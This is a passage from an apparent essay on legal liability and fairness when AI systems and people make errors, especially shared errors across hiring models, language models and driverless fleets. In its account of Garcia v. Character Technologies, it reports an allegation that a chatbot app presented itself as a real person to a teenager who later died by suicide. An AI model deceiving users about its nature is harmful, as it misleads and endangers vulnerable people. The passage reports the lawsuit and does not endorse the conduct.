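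Missing a tumour is usually less clearly negligent than leaving a sponge behind. The patient needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and if it was faint, the expert may not agree. Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, argue that a lapse is not necessarily negligence, since reasonable people sometimes lapse, and that liability for reasonable lapses distorts people's incentives to take care. So perhaps only some of the readers' 100 misses would lead to a successful claim.

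If a negligent reader is an employee, the hospital must pay too under *vicarious liability*, even if it hired, trained and supervised the reader impeccably. Much like the bed company with its cracked pin, the hospital pays for a scattered fault that it may have had no reasonable way to prevent. It is also liable for its own negligence if it schedules dangerous shifts or ignores complaints about a reader. However, many American radiologists are independent contractors, and hospitals can sometimes avoid liability for them.

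### The tumour program in court

If a court accepts that the tumour program is a product, the patient's claim depends on why the program or the reader missed the tumour. In every case, the patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

| Cause of the miss | What the patient must generally show | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital received a corrupted copy of the program | The copy departed from the developer's design | The developer, however careful |
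| Every copy misses the rare type | A reasonable alternative design would have found the tumour | The developer |
| The developer kept quiet about the blind spot | A reasonable warning would have prevented the harm | The developer |
| A reader overlooked the tumour | A competent reader would have seen it | The reader and, usually, the employer |
| The hospital ran dangerous shifts | Reasonable staffing would have prevented the miss | The hospital |

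If the rare type was unknown to medicine when the developer released the program, the patient would probably get nothing under the Restatement, because the risk was not foreseeable. But patients harmed by the corrupted copy would win even if the developer could not have foreseen the corruption either.

A finding about the design also applies much more widely than a finding about a reader. If a jury decides that the developer should have trained the program on more scans of the rare type, the reasoning holds at all fifty hospitals that use it, whereas a finding that one reader carelessly overlooked a tumour doesn't show that any other reader was careless. Rules of evidence widen the difference. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a driver's earlier carelessness to prove that the driver was careless this time, but they often admit evidence of similar accidents involving the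 same design.

A verdict formally settles only the dispute between the parties. Another jury may reach the opposite conclusion about the same product, and judges are reluctant to treat one loss as binding on a manufacturer that has won other cases. In practice, though, a loss encourages more claims. If each missed patient is owed $300,000, a hospital owes that much for one careless miss, while the developer of a defective design faces claims of $30 million for each year's misses. The size of these claims may help to explain why courts want evidence of a workable alternative before they rule a design defective.

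### The Ford Pinto

The best-known design case, the Ford Pinto, is widely misreported. Ford launched the small car in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, found that they would be unprofitable.

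The analysis put the cost of changing the fuel system at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It compared this with a total of about $49.5 million for 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each. Many people came to believe that Ford had used this calculation to decide how many Pinto drivers it would allow to be burned.

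Gary Schwartz, a professor of tort law, corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis for NHTSA in response to a proposed rule. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer. The figure of $200,000 per death was NHTSA's own. The engineers did not use the document to design the Pinto, and the jurors in the main trial never saw it. Mother Jones had put the deaths at 500 or more, while the official count that Schwartz cited was 27. A WardsAuto writer who had repeated the legend published a correction after a Ford manager pointed to Schwartz's article.

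Schwartz did not clear Ford, because although the Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car, the car did somewhat worse than its competitors in fires after rear-end collisions. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 13-year-old boy had suffered terrible burns. Jurors heard that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness and that changes costing a few dollars a car would have reduced the danger. In 1978 they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Indiana prosecutors then charged Ford with reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women. The legal scholar Richard Epstein wrote that steady bad publicity had inflamed feelings before that trial. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

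Ford knew only statistically that some Pintos would burn, so how much blame it deserves depends largely on whether it left out a precaution that was worth its cost. That depends on the dollar value placed on a life. Suppose a $10 part in each of two million Pintos would have prevented all 27 deaths. If each life is valued at $200,000, the total is $5.4 million, far less than the $20 million for the parts. At $1 million each, the total is $27 million, and Ford should have fitted the part. Counting burn injuries and later deaths would strengthen the case for fitting it.

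Schwartz also noticed that jurors may be outraged to learn that a company has made calculations like these, even though manufacturers ought to make them under the risk-utility test. A company that never estimates how many people its design will kill has been less careful than one that does, but it may look better in court. Researchers have since examined jurors' outrage at such calculations in experiments with mock jurors.

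### Judging a fleet by its record

A driverless car's design determines how it drives. Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed judging such cars by the performance of the whole fleet, since every car runs the same software. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year and injures 500 people, where human drivers would have injured 1,000. On Geistfeld's approach, a person hit by one of these cars could not prove a defect just by showing that an alert driver would have braked. The maker would generally owe nothing if the software worked as intended, the fleet had done well enough in testing, and the maker had properly disclosed the remaining risk.

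Geistfeld would still hold a maker liable for a programming error that makes a car malfunction, however careful the maker was, because the error counts like a broken part. A maker would also be negligent if its design did not treat passengers and bystanders equally. That might apply to a company that quickly corrected dangers to its passengers but was slow to correct those to children at bus stops.

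In an interview for *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a podcast by the law firm Tucker Ellis, Geistfeld argues that performance standards would give manufacturers certainty without holding back a life-saving technology. But the people in the remaining 500 crashes would bear some of the cost, because they would often have to rely on insurance if the car that hit them was working properly, whereas they could have sued a careless driver. A good average safety record can also hide a problem that is cheap to fix. If 50 of the 500 injuries happened at one kind of junction and a $1 million correction would prevent them, comparing the car with a reasonable alternative design would reveal this, but comparing it with human drivers would not.

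Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks that ordinary rules about fault can cope with robots, and that experts who want to replace them are ignoring history. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets jurors infer negligence from the fact that an accident happened. Grady found a paradox in how courts apply this rule. They allowed the inference when an airliner vanished in good weather, but not when a crab boat did. An airliner has so much safety equipment that few accidents are unavoidable, so a crash probably means that somebody failed to check or maintain something. A driverless car also removes the driver's lapses, so a crash is more likely to be the fault of the maker, the operator or whoever maintains the car.

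### Autopilot and a chatbot in court

The leading American case on driver-assistance software, *Benavides v. Tesla*, involved a careless driver as well as a disputed design. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

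The judge let two claims about the design go to trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it could not handle, and arguably did too little to make sure they paid attention. Autopilot switched off if a driver ignored repeated warnings, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. It had locked McGee out 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said a longer lock-out would have prevented the crash.

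Nobody could have predicted McGee's particular lapse, but Tesla could be sure that some of its drivers would drop their phones, and a designer has to allow for such lapses.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement and owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages after the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (February 2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

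In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to reverse the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Other Autopilot cases have ended differently. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that had hit a fire engine in California, so no jury ruled on the design (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

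*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which users converse with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that strict product liability covers tangible goods, not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claim proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order, which treats the app as a product where the claims concern defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

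A chatbot seldom gives exactly the same reply twice, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that anyone planned a particular harmful reply. Garcia's claim instead concerned lasting features of the app, such as the way it allegedly presented itself as a real person. Plaintiffs can therefore bring a design claim over a machine even if its individual errors vary from run to run.

Judge Conway decided only that the claim could go ahead, not whether the app was defective. In July 2025 the judge refused permission for an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The defendants, who included Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle this suit and several others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), and the court then dismissed the case (*Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, Mealey's, 2026). Chambers' *Product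 Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending to AI systems the approach they developed for social media, which focuses on what a platform's features do. But other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's order.

### A single European test

The European Union applies the same test to manufacturing and design defects. Under Directive 2024/2853, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, whether the problem is a cracked pin, a thin pin or a program's blind spot. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness or propose an alternative design, although a judge may consider alternatives in deciding what people can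 expect.

A developer can avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, unless a member state has restricted this defence. The defence would protect the developer of a program that missed a tumour type unknown to medicine. If doctors later identified that type while the developer still controlled the software, the developer could be liable for failing to supply a safety update.

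The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The judge will also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

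In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice went further for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It ruled that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the device itself was faulty. A patient could therefore claim the cost of surgery to replace a pacemaker that might never have failed. Patients have no similar claim merely because their radiologist's colleagues are careless.

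### Payment, punishment and proof

A company that has to pay for a cracked pin may have done nothing wrong. Suppose X-raying every pin would cost $15 million a year and prevent $10 million in injuries. Under the risk-utility test, the company is right not to do it, but it must still pay the $10 million. Courts make it pay so that patients are compensated and the price of the beds reflects the injuries they cause. Blame matters much more for *punitive damages*, which most states reserve for conduct such as consciously disregarding a danger.

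The large punitive awards against Ford and Tesla both followed claims about a design, but the jurors in both trials also heard evidence that the company knew of a danger and carried on, so the awards may not show that jurors blame companies more for systematic faults. Individuals can face punitive damages for the same reason. According to Grady, these damages are available against a driver who deliberately does not look for pedestrians, but an inadvertent failure to look is only a compliance error. The jurors in *Benavides* gave McGee twice Tesla's share of the responsibility, but he had already settled and was not a defendant, so the percentages do not show whom they would have punished more.

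Deterrence gives a better reason to be strict about systematic errors, since the threat of a lawsuit works best on errors people can correct. Grady quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that heavy penalties for uncontrollable absent-mindedness would only make people give up the activity. A hospital can still respond to the threat of liability for its readers' lapses by shortening their shifts. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, concluded that liability does make people safer, but by less than economists' models predict.

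A patient's need for compensation does not depend on the pattern of errors. Whether a program missed a tumour it could not have been expected to find or a blameless reader overlooked it, the patient has the same illness and the same bills, and under American rules may get nothing. New Zealand avoids this problem for many injuries, including some from medical treatment, by paying victims from a public scheme regardless of fault.

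One-off faults are often the hardest to prove, particularly when the accident has destroyed the product. Many states therefore let jurors infer a defect from the way a product failed. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. A systematic fault leaves better evidence. Years after the diagnosis, a patient's lawyer can run the tumour program again on the same scan and on a thousand others of the rare type, but nobody can reproduce a human reader's lapse of attention. If the program gave different answers on different runs, the lawyer might need to run it hundreds of times, and the developer would also need to have kept the old version.

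## Errors that fall on the same people or happen all at once

A court usually decides what one defendant did to one plaintiff. If ten companies use the same hiring program and all reject the same qualified applicant, each rejection is a small grievance that would hardly support a lawsuit. The greater harm is that nobody will hire the applicant, and no single company caused that. Errors that fall on the same person across companies can therefore matter even when each company's own record looks ordinary.

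### One rejection or ten

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, make this argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They begin with a single employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it doesn't help the employer find good workers. Creel and Hellman think it usually wrongs nobody, since employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. An employer who rejects people for their race does wrong them, and one who advertises criteria and then ignores them may too, but because of discrimination or a broken promise rather than arbitrariness.

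The same rule becomes troubling when employers throughout a sector apply it, because people without purple shoelaces then can't find work there. Exclusion on that scale damages a person's life enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Creel and Hellman add that even a useful rule may not be justified well enough, because the employers are the ones who benefit. The exclusion is more serious when more employers share the rule and when the opportunity matters more.

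A program can pick up a rule like this by accident when it learns a pattern that holds only in its training records. Creel and Hellman imagine records in which the few people who went to Williams College were all bad employees, so the program rejects later applicants from Williams. They also describe a real program that seemed to recognise pneumonia on lung scans but had learned to spot the word PORTABLE, which ambulance scanners stamped on their images. Buying programs from different suppliers may not help if the suppliers trained them on the same data.

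If 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 100 of them, there are 1,000 wrongful rejections in total, whether the employers reject the same 100 people or different ones.

| Wrongful rejections per person | People, if all ten employers make the same errors | People, if the employers err independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 349 |
| One | 0 | 387 |
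| Two | 0 | 194 |
| Three to nine | 0 | 70 |
| All ten | 100 | 0 |

If the employers err independently, the chance that no employer wrongly rejects a given applicant is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so about 651 of the 1,000 applicants receive at least one wrongful rejection. The chance that all ten employers wrongly reject a given applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 1,000 applicants is about one in ten million.

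Which pattern is worse depends on how much harm each further error adds for the same person. If every rejection wastes one afternoon, both patterns waste 1,000 afternoons. If the serious harm is having no job, identical errors leave 100 people without one and independent errors leave nobody without one. But sometimes the first error causes most of the harm. If ten shops each wrongly report 100 of the same 1,000 customers for theft, and one report is enough to give someone a police record, independent errors give 651 people a record and identical errors give only 100 people one.

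Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Picking on the Same Person* why the harm of being refused work depends on being refused everywhere. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society must be able to deal with one another as equals. A person whom one employer rejects still has other choices, but rejection by every employer keeps that person from taking part in society on equal terms. Bommasani and colleagues allow that losing most opportunities may be harmful enough. Counting those losses hardly changes the comparison, because if errors were independent, only one or two of the 1,000 applicants would lose half or more of the ten jobs.

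### How far real systems share their errors

The errors of real systems fall somewhere between identical and independent. In 2021 more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used hiring software from the same supplier, HireVue. These companies may still have rejected different people, since a supplier can adjust its program for each client and a client can overrule it.

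Bommasani and colleagues measure the overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. If two employers each reject 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of applicants would be rejected by both. If 4 per cent are rejected by both, the score is 4.

To find out whether shared data raises the score, they trained sets of models on census and credit records. The models in a set predicted different facts about the same person, such as whether that person had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In others, each learned from a separate sample of the same size. Sharing a sample generally raised the score, though not always, while average error rates stayed nearly the same, so a buyer who compared only error rates would not have noticed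 the difference.

The results for shared *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed. The researchers expected errors to overlap most among image classifiers built on the same foundation model, but they overlapped more among classifiers trained from scratch. Shared components therefore don't reliably predict shared errors, and a regulator would do better to measure the errors directly.

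*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions in faces and judging whether a text was favourable. In all eleven collections of test cases, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one collection of speech recordings, their error rates were 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If those errors were independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9 per cent.

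Improvements did little for the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved, 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected were in cases that both rivals also got wrong, but only 10 per cent of the errors it did correct were in such cases. In one year Amazon's system stopped misjudging 78 texts that its rivals had also misjudged, but started misjudging 78 others that they also got wrong.

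Some cases are hard, and any system may fail on a mumbled recording. Toups and colleagues found that all three systems were more likely to fail together on faces whose expressions people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that people found easy. For difficulty alone to explain the overlap in failures, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly three and a half times as hard as the average. Whether difficulty is the cause matters for blame, since nobody is at fault for failing to understand an unintelligible recording, but it matters much less to a person whom no system understands.

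People share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two programs with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the programs' did. The programs' errors overlapped most for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' overlap hardly varied with skin tone. With only two programs and two doctors, the study can't establish whose errors overlap more in general. But the dermatologists' overlap is a reason to doubt that a second human reader of the tumour scans would err independently of the first, and only then would a second reading catch 99 of the readers' 100 misses.

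*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. So were two more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be more alike.

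Comparing the models' agreement with random picking sets a low standard, because a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The vote did badly partly because the models shared errors and partly because weak and strong models counted equally.

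*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people more directly. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. The correlation also depends partly on the questions, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions as the models.

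Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a pool of 20, about 20 per cent received none. If every firm had used the same model, they would all have interviewed the same quarter, and the other 75 per cent would have received no interviews. Some applicants were unsuited to the job, so these are not rates of wrongful exclusion.

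A second simulation showed an advantage of sharing a model. In it, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm, so half would go without work however the firms chose. When all the firms used one model, they wanted the same people, who could then take the job they liked best. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to every firm. With random rankings, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but with a shared model, they were only about twice as likely. This helps people who have little time to apply for jobs. But only the people who were hired got better matches, and if the same model ranks applicants for next year's jobs, many of those rejected this year could be rejected again.

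### Ten thousand failures in one day

A shared fault can also make a system fail for everyone at once. For example, 10,000 driverless cars might each have a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking down in traffic. The breakdowns could be independent, or all the cars could share a fault that has a 1 per cent chance per year of stopping every one of them on the same day.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
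|---|---|---|
| Risk to each car per year | 1% | 1% |
| Average breakdowns per year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 |
| Chance of a year without breakdowns | Practically zero | 99% |

The shared fault can do more harm even though the average number of breakdowns is the same. If a city's tow trucks can clear 50 cars a day, they can handle 100 breakdowns spread over a year, but 10,000 at once would take them 200 days, and ambulances would be stuck in the meantime. Compensation may also fall short. A maker that owes each owner $20,000 pays about $2 million a year for independent faults. After a shared fault it would owe $200 million, and if it had only $40 million, each owner would get a fifth of what they were due. In both examples the shared fault does more harm per car, so even someone who cares only about total harm should prefer the independent faults.

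The risk of a shared fault is also much harder to measure. After a year of independent faults, the maker will have seen about 100 breakdowns and can put the rate at roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. Ten years without a shared failure would be only weak evidence that the risk is low, because even an annual risk of 26 per cent would leave a 5 per cent chance of no failure in that time. A maker that puts the risk at 1 per cent is probably relying on its engineers' judgement, and a cautious regulator may reasonably assume that it is higher.

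A maker could use several kinds of software to avoid shared failures, and check how often any two fail together. But Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that information about pairs isn't enough to determine how often all the systems fail together. Suppose each of three machines is down on half of all days, and any two are both down on a quarter of days. All three fail together on a quarter of days if each day is equally likely to bring down all three, only the first, only the second or only the third. But they never all fail together if the four equally likely outcomes each day are no failures or the failure of one of the three possible pairs.

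Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while an estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2 per cent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. The models failed on the same problems, not at the same moment, but a similar lesson applies to a mixed fleet. If ten independent versions of the software each ran in 1,000 cars, it would be almost impossible for the whole fleet to stop at once, but the maker can't infer that the versions are independent just because pairs of them seldom fail together.

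People who are *catastrophe-averse* go further and think that many deaths at once are worse than the same number of separate deaths, even after counting the extra harm and uncertainty. This view can favour options that kill more people on average. A regulator might have to choose between a shared fault with a 1 per cent chance of killing all 10,000 passengers, which kills 100 on average, and scattered faults that will kill about 150 of them. Choosing the scattered faults to avoid a catastrophe raises each passenger's risk of death from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Passengers who cared only about their own survival would all object, and a passenger who dies alone loses as much as one who dies with thousands of others.

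The best reply is that a disaster can destroy a community as well as its members. If the 10,000 passengers are the whole population of a town, killing them all leaves nobody to bring up children or carry on the town's customs. Avoiding that further loss could be worth some additional risk to each resident. The reply is much weaker if the passengers are strangers scattered across a continent. For most machines, then, overloaded services and poor estimates are better reasons to avoid simultaneous failure than the number of victims in itself.

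A concern for equality can be a reason to prefer simultaneous failure. If two people each have a 50% chance of dying, their risks may be linked so that exactly one dies, or so that both live or both die. The expected number of deaths is one in either case. Someone who is averse to catastrophe prefers that exactly one person dies, but someone who dislikes one person faring worse than another prefers that both live or both die. A fault that stops every car treats all the owners alike, whereas ten employers who make identical errors single out the same 100 people.

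Errors that happen together can also be easier to correct. If a faulty update makes the tumour program miss 100 tumours in one week and none in the rest of the year, the hospitals need to reread only that week's 200 or so scans to find them. If the 100 misses were scattered over the year, they would have to reread all 10,000. This helps only if someone notices the fault while the patients can still be treated, and it doesn't help when the error causes immediate harm, as in a car crash.

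### Whether human error is a fair lottery

If identical errors are objectionable because the same people always lose, letting chance decide who loses might be fairer. The philosopher John Broome gave an influential account of why lotteries can be fair, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies it to machines. On this account, people have a *claim* to something when fairness requires that they get it, for instance because they need or deserve it. Two patients who have waited equally long, and are alike in every other relevant way, have equal claims to a kidney. A hospital with one kidney can't satisfy both claims, but it can give each patient an even chance, which Broome regarded as the next best thing. If one patient's claim is slightly weaker, that patient should get a slightly smaller chance rather than none.

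Fairness in this sense depends only on how well people do compared with one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that fairness is perfectly achieved even if all the candidates get nothing. By that standard, the fault that stops every car would be perfectly fair. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for holding that fairness doesn't itself require satisfying anyone's claim. On either view, fairness can't be the only thing that matters, since nobody would choose a fleet that never works over one that sometimes breaks down.

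Broome's account seems to favour human readers over the tumour program. The readers give every patient a 99 per cent chance of a diagnosis, while the program is certain to diagnose 9,900 patients and miss the other 100, who have a rare type of tumour. But chance may also have decided who developed that type, and it is hard to see why a reader's random lapse would be fairer than a chance event in the patient's body months earlier. The important difference is that a second reader gives the patient another chance of a diagnosis, whereas running the program again repeats the error. Likewise, if ten employers share a program, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected by all ten.

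Human error may also be an unfair lottery. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) defends lotteries because they give people with equal claims an equal chance. He argues that this can be a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased. Human errors may well be biased, since many come from lasting habits and preferences.

A hiring example from Axt and Lai (2019), in *Reducing Discrimination*, shows how such a bias can hide behind equal error rates. A company considers 50 men and 50 women, and half of each group are well qualified. It makes 20 mistakes about the men and 20 about the women. But 15 of the mistakes about men consist of hiring someone less qualified, while 15 of the mistakes about women consist of rejecting someone well qualified. The company therefore hires 35 men and 15 women. (Axt and Lai give 30 and 20, which doesn't fit their assumption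 that half of each group are well qualified.)

In this example, a well-qualified woman has a 60 per cent chance of rejection and a well-qualified man a 20 per cent chance. If ten companies erred independently at these rates, all ten would reject about 6 well-qualified women in every 1,000, but only about 1 well-qualified man in every 10 million. Errors that look random in each company can therefore repeatedly fall on members of one group.

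Axt and Lai found biases of this kind in experiments with online volunteers, who accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society based on their grades, references and interviews. In one experiment, some volunteers also saw a photograph of each applicant. They were about 68 per cent accurate, compared with 70 per cent for volunteers who saw no photographs, and were more willing to accept good-looking applicants. In another, volunteers who saw the applicants' political party favoured their own side. Later experiments showed that the number of errors and their direction respond to different remedies. Time pressure led volunteers to make more errors but did not make those errors favour good-looking applicants more. A warning about favouritism made the errors less one-sided but no less frequent.

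The volunteers had nothing at stake, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about professional recruiters. Real employers also differ in their biases. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of large American firms in which 21 per cent accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. A victim of one biased firm could often find a fairer one, but not if all the firms adopted a program with the same bias.

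### Randomizing on purpose

Creel and Hellman propose that employers keep several models of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. If ten models each wrongly reject a different 100 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, picking at random leaves the number of errors about the same, but almost certainly no qualified applicant is rejected everywhere. The proposal can't help anyone all the models reject, and the evidence of shared errors suggests there may be many such people. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews even though each firm had picked its model at random.

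Jain and colleagues also propose drawing lots among candidates close to the cut-off. In one version, a programme with 1,000 places gives 500 to the top-ranked people and holds a lottery for the other 500 among the next 1,000. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, counting a place as well used if it went to someone who would otherwise have been out of work for at least a year. Without a lottery, about 63 per cent of places were well used. The lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, or 8 places in every 1,000. In a separate simulation with three or more decision-makers, using lotteries reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than a fifth, with a loss of about 2 percentage points.

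One objection to a lottery is that it adds mistakes the decision-maker could have avoided. Jain and colleagues consider pairs of patients who need the same kidney and whose claims to it depend on how likely they are to survive with it. In one pair the chances of survival are 51 and 49 per cent, and in another they are 99 and 1 per cent. Giving the kidney to the patient with the better chance saves 0.51 lives on average in the first pair and 0.99 in the second. A lottery weighted by the same percentages saves 0.5002 (0.51² + 0.49²) and 0.9802 (0.99² + 0.01²) respectively.

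In both cases the lottery leads to about one extra death per 100 pairs, but it helps the weaker candidate much more in the first, raising their chance of getting the kidney from zero to 49 per cent. In the second, it raises that chance to only 1 per cent. This supports limiting lotteries to close calls. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome's weighted lotteries, arguing that it would be very unfair if someone with a far weaker claim won. Jain and colleagues accept this point and let the strongest candidates skip the draw.

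Broome thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. In *Fairness versus doing the most good* (1994), he discusses how the two aims conflict when medical resources are rationed. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that a rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

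Another objection is that nobody can calculate the strength of people's claims precisely enough to weight a lottery. Jain and colleagues answer that any method of ranking people has this difficulty, and that a strict ranking hides it. If a program can't really tell whether the candidate in 500th place is better than the one in 501st, a lottery between them may do no worse than the ranking. They found some support for this in the Swiss records. With one type of model, drawing lots only among people whom differently trained versions ranked differently performed just 0.2 percentage points worse than a strict ranking.

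These arguments apply to scarce goods. Jain and colleagues would not randomize criminal verdicts, because each defendant is entitled to a correct verdict regardless of what happens to the others. Tumour scans are similar, since finding one patient's tumour doesn't prevent anyone else's from being found. A hospital could send each scan at random to either the program or a human reader. Patients with the rare type would then face about a 50 per cent chance of a miss instead of a certain one, patients with other types would face a 0.5 per cent chance instead of none, and there would still be about 100 misses. But if the program and a reader both checked every scan, and the hospital followed up whatever either of them found, only about one tumour would be missed. That would cost more and probably raise more false alarms, but if the hospital can afford it, it has no good reason to assign scans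 at random instead.

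## Warning, avoidance and consent

A hospital that divides scans at random between the tumour program and human readers spreads the program's misses over more patients. If the hospital knows which tumours the program misses, it can instead tell doctors and patients, who can avoid relying on the program in those cases.

Suppose a second reading by a person costs £20. The human readers' 100 misses could be anywhere, so finding nearly all of them requires rereading all 10,000 scans for £200,000, or about £2,000 per tumour found. If the program's misses all fall among the 200 patients with an inherited condition, rereading their scans costs £4,000, or about £40 per tumour. But knowing where the program's misses fall also gives those 200 patients a reason to refuse it, and no patient has a similar reason to refuse a human reader.

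### Learning when to distrust a machine

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of whether people can learn where a machine fails. Twenty-five online workers played each version of a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or sound. A worker could accept the label or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The right answers followed a randomly generated rule, so workers couldn't judge the objects for themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

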